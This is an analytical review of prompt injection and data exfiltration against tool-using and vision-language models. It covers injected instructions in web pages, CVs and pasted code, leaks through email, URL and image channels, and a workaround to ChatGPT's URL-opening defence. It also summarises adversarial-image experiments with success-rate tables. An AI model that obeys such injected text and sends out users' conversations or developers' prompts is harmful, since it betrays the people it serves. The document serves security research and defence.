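# Leaking hidden context and templates through prompt injection in tool-using language models

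## What a tool-using assistant holds and how it can be made to send it out

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts, one small piece at a time, the text that should come next. On its own it can only produce text, but developers now connect such models to other software, so that an assistant built on one can search the web, read a mailbox, run code or book a flight. An attacker who gets text or an image in front of the model may cause the assistant to use these connections to send out the user's conversation, documents it has fetched, or the instructions its developer wrote for it. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection, a term from 2022 for input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. They use the term exfiltration for the transfer of private data to a place the attacker can read.

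### One request from start to finish

*Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a leak with the user message "Please book me a trip to France, my bank account number is 1234". This message is only a small part of the model's context window, which is all the text and images the model has when it produces its next output. The system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and is normally hidden from the user, is near the top, along with descriptions of the available tools. Next come any earlier turns of the conversation and whatever the product has stored about the user from past sessions, followed by the user's message. If the assistant then looks up hotels, the text of their web pages is added to the context window.

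The text at the top can be longer than what the developer wrote. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Define tools*, the company's API builds one system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and the developer's prompt.

All of this reaches the model as a single stream. A chat is "still just a sequence of tokens" (words or parts of words), according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The chat template, a fixed layout with special markers around each part, shows who is speaking. Templates differ even between models trained from the same base, and the wrong markers make a model perform far worse.

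OpenAI has published harmony, the template for its gpt-oss models. Every message in it has one of five roles, which also determine priority when instructions conflict: system first, then developer, user, assistant and tool. The role names can be confusing because harmony's system message holds details such as the date and the model's identity, while the text that most people call the system prompt goes in the developer message, along with the definitions of the developer's own tools. The France request would appear between markers that open and close a user message. A hotel page that a tool had fetched would carry the tool's name and the lowest rank.

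To find flights, the model writes a tool call, which is output in a set format that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a flight search with France as the destination. Separate code, the runtime, carries out the call, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how the runtime scans everything the model writes and pauses generation when it detects the tool-call format. The runtime then executes the call with the arguments it finds there, puts the result into the context window and lets the model continue. In harmony, a special marker at the end of the call signals the pause. In the last step, according to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the application sends the tool definitions, the original prompt, the call and its result back to the model, which then writes a reply in ordinary language.

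The user usually sees only that reply. Fu and colleagues note that the runtime hides the call itself. Harmony sorts the model's output into channels. The "final" channel carries the answer shown to the user, while tool calls normally travel on the others. Nothing in this basic cycle checks why the model wrote a call. A call to send an email has the same format whether the user wanted the email or a line on a hotel page prompted it, and the runtime executes it in both cases.

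### Attacker and victim

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's. The victim is the developer or the company that runs the assistant. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves instructions in something the assistant will read on another person's behalf. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of software that scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him, and the victim is the recruiter who relies on the score. For the traveller to France, the attacker might be whoever wrote a hotel page with a hidden request to email the conversation to a stranger.

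Researchers often sort these attacks by whether they arrive in a user message or in tool output, which usually gives the same result as sorting them by who wrote the text and whom it works against. The results differ when a user unknowingly pastes in someone else's attack. Fu and colleagues describe a job-seeker who finds a garbled prompt on a public marketplace, believes it will polish her cover letter, and pastes it into a chatbot along with the letter. The text arrives as a user message, but it leaks her personal details. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (Schwartzman, 2024) relies on a similar accident, in which the user pastes a long piece of code and overlooks an instruction inside it. Both cases belong with indirect injection, because the words come from someone other than the user and work against the user.

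### Why a model takes data for instructions

Prompt injection looks much like an older database problem, in which a visitor could type a database command into a web form and the database would run it. Programmers solved that problem with queries that keep commands and input separate, so that the database never treats input as a command. David C argues that language models can't make this separation because they only ever predict the next token. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges has tricked into acting for them. He doubts that the model can be repaired the way ordinary confused deputies can, and he advises developers to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools.

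The template's markers are supposed to show the model which role each piece of text belongs to, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well this works. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers of each of the five roles and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the markers' effect on that activity. They then placed user messages from 200 real conversations inside tool markers, which is roughly where a command on a hotel page would appear. Across four models, the style of the messages outweighed the markers, and the classifier gave them an average probability of 76 to 88% of being user text and at most about 20% of being tool output.

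This carried over into behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, the researchers kept the command fixed and varied the words around it, sometimes claiming that the user had written it. The success rate rose from 2% where the command registered least as user text to 70% where it registered most. The relation held even among templates that claimed the same role, which makes it less likely that the changed wording raised compliance in some other way. All four models are mid-sized (20 to 120 billion parameters), so these results can't establish how the largest commercial models behave.

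The two accounts differ slightly. David C holds that the model makes no distinction at all, while Ye and colleagues find that the markers do leave a trace, which their classifier could learn from, but that a stronger signal overrides it. If they are right, different training might strengthen the trace. There would also be reason to distrust a refusal, since a model may refuse to upload a password file because its training included many such attacks, without detecting that the request came from a web page. A new wording could then succeed.

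### Two senses of "hidden", and three targets

A tool call is hidden from the user, who is the victim. Fu and colleagues list several common formats for these calls: a function name with its arguments in brackets, a JSON record, tags like those in a web page, and the short notation that makes a chat window display an image. An attack can use any of these, but the attacker has to know which one the assistant uses, which is often possible.

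A system prompt is also hidden from the attacker, and in a prompt-extraction attack he is trying to obtain its wording. He may be an ordinary user of the product or a competitor posing as one. He can leak a traveller's bank details without learning any of the system prompt.

Attacks also differ in what they try to make the model output. The simplest target is a fixed string, which is the same whatever the user wrote. Bailey and colleagues give the example of a sentence inviting the user to download a guide from the attacker's website. A fixed string can also be a tool call, such as one that deletes the user's emails, and the call doesn't have to contain any private information.

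In a leak-context attack, the attacker chooses a template for the output, including the tool, the address and the layout, and the model has to copy the user's context into a gap in it. Bailey and colleagues tested this with an email call. For the France request, the model would output an email to the attacker with the request and the account number in its body. The same attack on the next user would have to produce a different body. In Fu and colleagues' variant, the model picks out only telling words or personal details.

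An attacker who wants the verbatim text of the system prompt cannot specify it in advance because he does not know it, even though it may be the same for every user of the product. He also cannot easily tell a faithful copy from a plausible invention.

### What a leak needs

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about these attacks, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together make an assistant dangerous: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The travel assistant meets all three once it has the account number, reads hotel pages and can send email. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, though the injected text may still distort the assistant's answers. When the attacker is the user and wants the system prompt, he needs no separate channel because he can read it in the assistant's reply.

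Email is the most obvious way to send out stolen text, since the attacker's address goes in one argument and the text in another. Sending mail only to the user's own inbox is not necessarily safe, because a message can contain external images that leak data when the user opens it. Willison noted this route in a Microsoft product in May 2026.

Web requests are a less obvious way to send data out. To fetch a page, software sends the page's address to the server that holds it, and the server's owner can record every address it receives. If the model adds "France" and "1234" to the end of an address on an attacker's server, the attacker can read them in his records. In 2024, ChatGPT defended against this by opening only addresses that appeared word for word in the prompt. Schwartzman got round this by supplying a list of ready-made addresses, one for each age bracket, and having the model open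 the one that fitted the user. The model added nothing to the address, but the attacker could tell the user's age bracket from which one it opened. With six addresses, as in his demonstration, a single visit conveys less than three bits of information (log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6), which is enough for an age bracket but far too little for a bank account number. A small box told the user that ChatGPT had opened a page, but only after the data had been sent.

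Images can leak data in the same way, and the user is less likely to notice. Many chat windows display an image when the model writes its address in the right notation, and the user's browser fetches it automatically. In Fu and colleagues' demonstration, the address contained the user's personal details and the image was a single transparent pixel, so the user saw an empty reply.

### What counts as success

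Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of trials that meet the study's own definition of success. The rate depends heavily on that definition. In one of their agent tests, Ye and colleagues counted a trial as a success only when the agent had uploaded the file to a remote server. Other studies judge the text the model wrote.

An output counts as a syntax match if it has the format that the runtime needs to execute the call, whatever the arguments contain, so an email call with an empty body passes. An exact match must be identical to the intended text, and a single stray word makes it fail. Bailey and colleagues required an exact match for fixed strings, reasoning that a garbled web address is useless to the attacker. For leaks, they required the correct template with the user's message somewhere in the body. For some attacks they also recorded the edit distance, which is the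 smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the output into the intended text. For example, "Frances" is at distance 1 from "France".

The France request shows how much the results of these measures can differ. Bailey and colleagues give the second and third outputs below as examples of a success and a failure; the other two follow from the definitions.

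| Output for the France request | Syntax match | Bailey and colleagues' leak test | Exact match | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct email call, with the message as its body | pass | pass | pass | 0 |
| Same call, with "Assistant: " before the message in the body | pass | pass | fail | 11 |
| Message intact, but the tool's name has "Call" added to it | fail | fail | fail | 4 |
| Correct email call with an empty body | pass | fail | fail | 63 |

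The second output would deliver the account number to the attacker even though it doesn't exactly match the intended text. The third is closer to that text but would deliver nothing, because the runtime has no tool of that name.

Fu and colleagues apply a looser syntax test, which passes if a valid call appears anywhere in the output. Bailey and colleagues compare the whole output with the template, so a polite sentence before the call would fail their test but not Fu and colleagues'. The looser test is more realistic for a runtime that scans everything the model writes. Only for outputs with correct syntax, Fu and colleagues also measure word extraction precision, the share of the words sent out that occur in the conversation. If a call carried "trip", "France", "bank" and "hotel", three of the four would be in the traveller's message and the precision would be 75%. A call that carried only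 "France" would score 100% even though it left out the account number.

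## Adversarial-image experiments on fixed strings and filled-in tool calls

An adversarial image is a picture that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model respond as the attacker wants. The technique was first used to make programs that label photographs give wrong labels. A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and replies in text, which may be a tool call if the assistant has tools. If the traveller to France showed the assistant an altered photograph from a hotel's website, the altered pixels would be in the same context window as the bank account number.

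Pixels suit this kind of attack better than words because they can be changed in tiny steps. An attacker with white-box access can compute how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of the output he wants, adjust every pixel slightly to raise that probability, and repeat. *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that random noise in an image moved a model's output probabilities more than synonyms in the prompt did. That comparison is only suggestive, because no common scale equates an amount of noise with a number of synonyms.

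### Training one image for many requests

The attacker has to finish the picture before he knows what the user will type. Bailey and colleagues therefore optimised each image against a large collection of requests at once, so that it would also work on requests outside the collection. They searched for the image x̂ that minimises a sum:

x̂ = arg minₓ Σ L(M(x, ctx), B(ctx)), summed over every ctx in C

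Here ctx is the text a user might send, and C is the collection of such texts. M(x, ctx) is the model's prediction when it receives the image x with that text, and B(ctx) is the output the attacker wants in response. L is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives the wanted output a lower probability. If the wanted output consists of the tokens b₁, b₂ and so on, the penalty for one request is

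L = −Σₜ log P(bₜ | x, ctx, b₁ … bₜ₋₁)

At each position, the researchers give the model the correct beginning of the target and apply a penalty that grows as the model's probability for the correct next token falls. They change only the image's pixels, not the model's weights.

The target B is constant for the fixed string, but for the leak, B(ctx) is the email call with ctx in its body, so the target changes with the request while the image stays the same.

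The researchers attacked LLaVA, an open research model that joins an image encoder to a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The requests came from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers that an OpenAI model had generated. The researchers spent up to twelve hours per image on a single data-centre processor, kept the version that did best on 100 validation requests, and tested it on 1,000 others. They required an exact match for the fixed string, but for the leak they allowed extra words around the user's message in the body of the email.

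### A fixed string against a leaked request

Bailey and colleagues repeated both attacks under several limits on what the attacker may change. One kind of limit, written ε, restricts how much each pixel's colour values may differ from those in the original photograph. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. At ε = 8/255, each value may change by at most 8, and at 32/255 by at most 32, about an eighth of the full range.

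In the patch tests, the attacker controls only what is inside a square, as he would if the assistant looked at a screenshot of a page containing his picture. A stationary patch always appears in the same place, while a moving patch appears at a random position each time. The percentages in brackets show how much of the image the patch covers.

| Limit on the attacker | Fixed string | Leaked request |
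|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| ε = 32/255 | 100% | 96% |
| ε = 16/255 | 99% | 90% |
| ε = 8/255 | 99% | 73% |
| ε = 4/255 | 94% | 80% |
| ε = 2/255 | 0% | 0% |
| Stationary patch, 100 pixels wide (20%) | 100% | 92% |
| Stationary patch, 80 pixels wide (13%) | 100% | 79% |
| Stationary patch, 60 pixels wide (7%) | 95% | 4% |
| Moving patch, 200 pixels wide (80%) | 99% | 36% |
| Moving patch, 160 pixels wide (51%) | 98% | 0% |
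| Optimised text instead of an image | 13.5% | 0% |

The leak attack never succeeded more often than the fixed-string attack, and it usually succeeded less often when the attacker was limited in how they could change the image. Without those limits, both attacks worked on every test request. A moving patch covering half the image still made the model output the fixed string 98% of the time, but it never produced a leak.

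The ε rows give the fairest comparison because the researchers optimised both targets with the same step size. They used different step sizes for the patches, so some of the gap in those rows may come from tuning. In the ε rows, the leak succeeded more often at 4/255 than at 8/255, although any image that meets the tighter limit also meets the looser one. With 1,000 test requests, the standard error of each rate is below 1.5 percentage points, so the choice of requests can't easily explain this seven-point difference. More likely, one optimisation run went better than the other, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single cell.

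The email call is also longer than the fixed sentence and full of punctuation, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gap comes from copying the user's words. Another experiment helps a little. The researchers gave each of five random ImageNet photographs its own template, with two random dictionary words before the user's message and two after it. At ε = 32/255, the images succeeded 90% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. So the attack doesn't depend on a familiar tool format or one particular photograph, but it still failed on one request in ten with only four fixed words to get right. Bailey and colleagues attribute the drop from 96% to settings that they had tuned on a photograph of the Eiffel Tower and didn't retune.

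The text attack in the last row was greedy coordinate gradient, then the leading method for optimising attack text. It added 32 meaningless tokens to the end of each request. Its failure shows the limits of one method in 2023. *Imprompter* later used optimised text to leak personal details.

In all these tests, the researchers examined what LLaVA wrote, with no mailbox attached, and the "private" context was a single instruction, usually one line long. A working assistant's context window would hold much more, and the experiment doesn't show how much of it an image could make a model copy.

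### Five tool calls alongside a normal answer

A successful leak in that experiment consists only of the email call, so the traveller would get no answer about France and might become suspicious. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023) set a harder goal in *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples*. They wanted the model to answer the user normally and then add a tool call, which the runtime would hide from the user. Fu led the work on *Imprompter* a year later.

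Their objective has a term for each thing the attacker wants:

loss = −log P(call | request, answer, image) − λᵣ log P(answer | request, image) + λᵢ × size of the change to the image

The first term rewards the tool call, and the second rewards an ordinary answer, for which the researchers used the model's reply to the unaltered picture. The third term penalises visible changes. An attacker can trade success against concealment by adjusting the weights λᵣ and λᵢ.

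The researchers attacked LLaMA-Adapter, another open model, again with white-box access. They chose five tool calls and ordered them from the one they expected to be easiest to the hardest. The first deletes all the user's email. The next two send fixed messages, one a short greeting and the other a longer advertisement with a link. The fourth books a flight with fixed details, in the JSON format that ChatGPT used for its Expedia plugin. The fifth, the only leak-context attack, displays an image from a web address that contains the user's own words.

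They tried each call on three pictures and optimised each image three times, reporting only the best result because an attacker would also use the best image. This choice matters a great deal because two runs that differed only in their random starting point could produce a nearly perfect attack and a useless one. That variation makes the uneven ε results for LLaVA less surprising.

Each cell in the table below shows the syntax-match rate followed by the exact-match rate, both in percent. A volunteer wrote the 50 test questions, all about the picture.

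| Tool call | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all email | 98 / 98 | 90 / 90 | 92 / 92 |
| Send a short fixed email | 98 / 98 | 92 / 92 | 100 / 100 |
| Send a long fixed email | 100 / 100 | 100 / 68 | 86 / 0 |
| Book a fixed flight | 22 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 46 / 44 |
| Load a web address with the user's words | 34 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 32 / 10 |

According to the paper's abstract, the images produce correct tool syntax "almost always", in about 98% of cases, but that figure describes the easy targets. The average syntax-match rate is 66% over all fifteen cells, and it falls to 41% on a second set of 64 questions unrelated to the picture. On those questions, the web address contained the exact words 6%, 0% and 8% of the time. The traveller's request would belong with this second set if the hotel photograph were only incidental to it.

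With 50 questions, 2% is one success and 10% is five, so the differences between pictures in the last row mean little. The flight booking is a more informative comparison. It is a fixed string, yet it usually failed too, so a constant target doesn't guarantee success when the format is long and intricate. But when the booking call was valid, its details were nearly always right, whereas a valid web address usually contained the wrong words.

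When the target was the long email, the model responded to the third image with a valid email call for 43 of the 50 questions, but none of the calls contained the text the attacker wanted. A runtime would have sent all 43 messages. A fixed target can therefore also produce a call with correct syntax and wrong contents, although in this study that happened mainly with one long message.

Fu and colleagues then dropped the penalty on visible changes to allow larger ones. They measured the distortion with a structural similarity index, on which 1 means identical and, by their account, people usually can't see the difference at 0.9 or above. The attacks in the table scored around 0.9. When the first picture was allowed to degrade to about 0.5, where the distortion is obvious, the flight booking rose to 98% on both syntax match and exact match. The web address reached 100% syntax match but only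 20% exact match. On the unrelated questions, syntax match and exact match were 53% and 52% for the booking, and 59% and 36% for the web address.

This nearly isolates the copying step, since the image now controlled the fixed part of both calls on every or nearly every question about the picture. But the model also had to encode the user's words, because a web address can't contain spaces, and Bailey and colleagues' email call didn't require that. Exact match is also a strict test of theft, since an address that dropped one word could still deliver the account number. The two rates for the first picture in the table, 34% and 2%, are better read as upper and lower bounds on the share of questions that would have given the attacker something useful.

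To test how well the attack was concealed, three graduate students judged whether replies seemed reasonable and natural. They accepted 48% of ordinary replies and 37% of replies under attack when the question was about the picture, and 86% and 77% when it was unrelated. GPT-4 was given one reply from an attacked conversation and three ordinary replies to the same question. It picked out the attacked one 83% of the time for questions about the picture and 69% of the time for unrelated questions, compared with 25% by chance. Another model can therefore often detect the attack's effect on replies, even when people find them acceptable.

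Fu and colleagues argue that low success rates on the hard targets are good enough for an attacker, because an inconspicuous image can spread until it reaches enough victims. This is convincing for an attacker who posts an image widely and doesn't care whose data comes back, but it hardly applies to one who wants a particular traveller's account number and may get only one attempt.

### Results on newer vision models

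Later studies attacked newer open models, but with fixed strings. In 2025, Wang, Wang and colleagues attacked versions of LLaVA, Phi-3, Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL. They combined 10 images, 5 prompts and 10 target outputs, and the attack succeeded about 90% of the time on average, with GPT-4o judging whether the output met the goal. They report that longer targets are harder to force. Another of their tests, labelled "privacy breaches", reached 98 to 100% success at ε = 8/255. In that test, they paired each image with a prompt they had written to draw out sensitive information, so it doesn't show the kind of leak discussed here, in which a model sends away an unsuspecting user's words.

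In the main test, they also built each image for one particular prompt, which seriously limits an attacker who doesn't know what the victim will ask. Another team, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), tested the 2025 attack on Qwen2.5-VL in *Attention Hijacking*. The attack produced its target 86% of the time with the original question, 15% with a rewording and 0.3% with an unrelated question.

The 2026 team looked for the cause in the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes when the model writes a token. The output still drew mainly on the image when the attack worked with a new question, but the user's text regained influence when the attack failed. The team's own attack keeps the image dominant by adding a penalty to the objective. They tested it on 100 photographs at ε = 16/255, with five targets ranging from one word to a seventeen-word sentence,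 and counted only exact matches as successes. The table gives the results for one of their two datasets.

| Model | Original question | Reworded question | Unrelated question | Best earlier attack, unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 98.0% | 86.0% | 67.4% | 23.8% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 97.8% | 97.1% | 95.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.0% | 79.0% | 66.2% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 98.0% | 89.0% | 64.5% | 29.6% |

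These averages over 100 photographs are a better guide to an attacker's typical chances than the best of three runs on one picture. They also show that models newer than the original LLaVA remain vulnerable to fixed-string attacks with unfamiliar questions, at least at the tested sizes of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On InternVL-2.5, the new attack reached 96% on unrelated questions even without the rewordings of each question that the team used in training, while no earlier attack exceeded 15% with them. The rewordings could therefore explain only part of the improvement.

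These rates can't be used as estimates for leaks, because Wang and colleagues tested no tool calls and no copied context. Their method also works by reducing the influence of the user's text, which a model has to read in order to copy it, so it might make a leak harder. Success also fell with longer targets. In a test on InternVL-2.5 with lists of 20 to 100 random words, success with the original question stayed above 90% up to about 60 words and then declined, and it declined most with unrelated questions. An email call that contained a long conversation would be longer than most of these targets.

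An output can vary with the user's question without repeating the user's words. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained images to act as hidden instructions about how to answer. The model still responds to the question, but with a political slant, in French, or with a link the attacker chose. They trained on questions and answers that ChatGPT had written to follow the hidden instruction. On three open models, the images were about as effective as the same instructions in plain text, and in some cases more effective. LLaVA, for example, didn't switch to Spanish when told to in words but did when the image carried the instruction. None of the twelve instructions they tested sends private data anywhere, though a link in the answer could lead the user to the attacker's site. Many different answers would also count as successes, whereas a leak needs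 the particular words "France" and "1234".

Zhang and colleagues describe Bailey and colleagues' main method as producing predefined strings whatever the user asks. That description fits the fixed-sentence attack but not the email leak, whose output depends on the user's request.

Websites and chat programs often compress or resize pictures, so an adversarial image may also have to survive processing before it reaches the model. Bailey and colleagues tested random noise and JPEG compression on LLaVA, with fixed strings only. Images with a larger ε withstood noise better, and moving patches held up well against both noise and compression. The moving patches contained recognisable shapes, including words from the target sentence and what looked like a download arrow. The researchers suspect that the attack works through these shapes and that they survive the added noise. They hadn't trained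 the images to resist processing, so an attacker who did might get better results.

In the 2026 experiments on InternVL-2.5, which also targeted a fixed string, the success rate with unrelated questions fell from 99.6% to 74% after cropping, 70% after either noise or rotation, and 62% after JPEG compression. Leaks have a lower success rate under most limits even before the image is processed, and they may be more fragile, but neither study measured them after processing.

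### Attacking a model without its weights

All the success rates above come from images that the researchers built with the attacked model's weights and tested on that same model. To attack a closed commercial model this way, an attacker would have to build the image on an open model and hope it also works on the closed one.

Bailey and colleagues used the fixed sentence to test whether an image trained on one model works on another. Images trained on LLaVA never worked on BLIP-2, another open model, and images trained on BLIP-2 never worked on LLaVA. They then trained one image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together. It controlled both models, succeeding 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but it never worked on BLIP-2, which was not used in the training.

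The joint image's loss on BLIP-2 did fall during training, from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If those figures are averages per token, the typical probability of each target token rose from under 1% to roughly 2–5%. That is far too low to produce a whole sentence, but the researchers took the drop in loss as a reason to try larger groups of models.

Adversarial images still transfer poorly between newer models in the studies that looked at this. Wang and colleagues name poor transfer between architectures as a limitation of their 2025 attack. *Attention Hijacking* tested images built on InternVL-2.5 against Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and DeepSeek-VL, and found weak transfer for its own method and three older ones. The paper suggests that these models differ too much in how they encode images and distribute attention. All these attempts used fixed strings, and Fu and colleagues didn't test transfer.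 The leak was harder to produce than a fixed string even on the model the attacker had trained on, so there is little reason to expect it to transfer more easily, though none of these studies measured that directly.

Other kinds of image attack do transfer. Bailey and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 whose images misled models that the attackers had no access to, but these images changed what the model took the picture to show and contained no hidden instructions. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), tabulates the experiments in 65 works, of which 36 assume black-box access, 16 assume white-box access, and the rest assume partial access or a mixture. These attacks have many goals, including wrong answers and harmful content, so the count doesn't show that black-box attackers can make a model fill in a tool call.

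White-box access is a realistic assumption for products that run on open models, since anyone can download the weights. For other products, an attacker can use the simpler method of writing the instruction in the picture as ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues tried this with faint text on their three models, but it failed because those models couldn't reliably read even black letters on a white background. If a model reads printed text well, the user lacks that accidental protection, and an attacker can deliver an indirect prompt injection through a picture without the weights or any optimisation.

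## Why filling in a template is harder than forcing a fixed string

Bailey and colleagues offer what they call a likely explanation for the difference between their two attacks. An image that forces a fixed string only has to make the model produce one text, while an image that leaks the user's message has to make it reproduce a template exactly and fill it with text that changes every time. They didn't test this explanation, but their figures and those of several other studies allow a partial test.

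### Three parts that must all succeed

The chance of a leak is a product of three probabilities:

P(leak) = P(opening) × P(copy | opening) × P(closing | opening, copy)

In the email call, the opening runs from the tool's name to the quotation mark before the body. The copy is the user's message, and the closing is the quotation mark and bracket that end the call. The vertical bar means "given". If each part succeeds 90% of the time once the earlier parts are in place, the whole call succeeds 73% of the time.

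The same multiplication applies to single tokens. As an illustration, suppose each token has the same independent chance of being correct. At 99.9% per token, an output of 15 tokens succeeds 98.5% of the time and one of 90 tokens 91.4%. At 99% per token, the figures are 86.0% and 40.5%. Fifteen tokens make a short sentence, and a call that carries a few lines of conversation could easily reach 90. A drop from 99.9% to 99% per token would therefore make most leaks of that length fail, while a short fixed sentence would still usually succeed.

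In many experiments, the model always writes its most probable token. A token with a probability of 60% is then always written, so the per-token figure is better understood as the share of requests for which the model gets that token right.

### How much length can explain

If length alone explained the difference, a leak k times as long as the fixed string should have a success rate equal to the fixed string's rate raised to the power k. Since k depends on the two texts and not on the image, it should stay about the same however much of the image the attacker controls. The table gives the ratio of the two success rates in Bailey and colleagues' experiment and the k needed to produce that ratio.

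| Limit on the attacker | Leak rate ÷ fixed-string rate | k needed |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 32/255 | 0.96 | at least 7 |
| ε = 16/255 | 0.91 | about 10 |
| ε = 8/255 | 0.74 | about 31 |
| ε = 4/255 | 0.85 | about 4 |
| Stationary patch, 60 pixels wide | 0.04 | about 63 |
| Moving patch, 200 pixels wide | 0.36 | about 102 |

Some of these values are rough, because a fixed-string rate of 99% may be a rounded 98.6% or 99.4%, but rounding can't bring 63 close to 4. The fixed sentence has 58 characters, and so does the empty email template with its address placeholder. The France request adds 63 characters, which makes the leak about twice as long as the sentence. Brackets and quotation marks tend to take up more tokens than ordinary words do, so the ratio in tokens may be three or four. Length could explain the gap at ε = 4/255, but not the others.

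Assuming that each word succeeds or fails independently also describes these attacks poorly. In *Semantic Router*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one set of altered pixels, such as a thin frame around the picture, to produce different outputs depending on what the picture showed. With two possible outputs, the attack on Qwen2.5-VL succeeded 93% of the time when each output was a single word and 78% of the time when each was 15 words. If each of the 15 words had an independent 93% chance of success, the full output would have succeeded only 34% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that once the model has written a wrong token early on, later tokens become easier to control. The success of Wang and colleagues' images with long lists of random words fits this account.

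### Symbols, changing content and limited control

Changing content is only one reason a tool call can be hard to force. Tool calls are also full of brackets, field names and quotation marks that seldom follow a user's question in ordinary chat, so it may be hard to make a model write them even when the attacker's text is fixed. Fu and colleagues tested a flight booking in JSON and a long email with a web address, both with fixed text. The booking failed on most questions, and one of the three pictures never produced the email exactly.

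Unnatural output does not reliably stop an attack either. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) made a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model answer with a preselected string of random numbers. Adding 256 optimised tokens of text to the prompt raised the probability of that answer from 0% to 100%. Bailey and colleagues' results also suggest that unnatural output does not explain all of the difficulty, because the leak still failed on one request in ten when their templates contained random words and no symbols.

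The cost of making the output depend on the input is visible in Li and colleagues' work. With one-word targets, success on Qwen2.5-VL fell from 93% for two targets to 66% for five and 31% for nine. They offer a geometric reason, which they describe as qualitative. Two similar inputs can lead to different outputs only if the altered pixels magnify the difference between them inside the model. The magnification needed is

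ρ = distance between the required internal representations ÷ distance between the inputs

and if ρ is greater than the most the model's image encoder can supply, no alteration will work.

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, found a related limit in small language models of 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. He altered the numbers that represent the first few tokens inside the model, much as an image supplies numbers directly. The longest text he could force followed a simple formula:

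t_max = κ × f × a / n

Here a is the number of token positions the attacker controls, f is the fraction of the numbers at each position that the attacker can change, and n is the number of contexts that each need their own output. The constant κ depends on the model and was about 24 for Fort's 70-million-parameter model. At that value, full control of ten positions would determine about 240 output tokens for one context, but only two or three for each of 100 contexts.

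To leak a message, an image has to carry only one instruction, in effect "put the message here", because the model can already copy text from its context window. Bailey and colleagues tested each image on 1,000 requests that were not used to train it, so the image could not have stored the answers. Li and colleagues' pixels and Fort's altered numbers did have to encode every answer, and a leak would be hopeless if it worked that way. Their results show that producing outputs that vary with the input uses up an attacker's control, but copying probably uses less of it than these results suggest.

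Geiping and colleagues came closer to testing the copying and the tool call separately. On the same Llama 2 model, optimised text made a customer-service bot promise a refund 100% of the time, and made the model repeat system prompts not used in the optimisation 90.4% of the time. When the model also had to send the system prompt through a hypothetical email tool, the rate fell to 54.7%. If making the call were as easy as promising the refund, and copying the prompt into it as easy as repeating it, the combined attack should have succeeded about 90% of the time. The lower rate suggests that doing both at once adds difficulty.

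The comparison has weaknesses. Geiping and colleagues define success as the average overlap between the output and the target, so 54.7% is not the share of complete leaks. Each figure comes from a single attack text, and other texts built only for repetition scored between 63% and 82% on the same model with another set of system prompts. The refund attack also had to work on only one conversation, while the repetition attacks had to work on many.

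Limited control fits the uneven ratios in the table better than length does. When Bailey and colleagues shrank their stationary patch from 100 to 60 pixels wide, the fixed string fell only from 100% to 95%, while the leak fell from 92% to 4%. Li and colleagues observed a similar collapse. Their 7,056-pixel frame still achieved 42% on LLaVA with nine targets, but four corner patches totaling 1,600 pixels achieved 0% with eight. A harder target apparently needs more control, so the leak fails at a patch size that is still large enough for a fixed string.

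Distorting the image further improved the format of the output for Fu and colleagues but did not improve the copying. When they let the similarity score of their first picture fall from 0.60 to 0.52, syntax match for the web address with the user's words rose from 94% to 100% on questions about the picture, but exact match fell from 30% to 20%. They call copying the message and encoding it for a web address "extremely difficult" for the model. LLaVA only had to copy, and it did so every time when there was no limit on changes to the image.

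### What the comparison leaves uncertain

The size of the gap in Bailey and colleagues' experiment is uncertain for several reasons. The step size for the patches was ten times larger for the fixed string than for the leak, which may explain part of the collapse at 60 pixels. Each image was also chosen by its results on only 100 requests, which adds some luck, as the leak's uneven results at ε = 8/255 and 4/255 suggest. But the scoring rule was looser for the email body, and an equally strict rule would have made the gap wider.

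A low success rate can also mean that a working image exists but the search was too weak to find it. Li and colleagues used Bailey and colleagues' method as a baseline on their own task. With two targets and the frame, the baseline scored 0% on both LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, while Li and colleagues' method scored 95% and 93%. Most of the improvement came from changing how the search represents pixel values. The 4% for the small patch is therefore best taken as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

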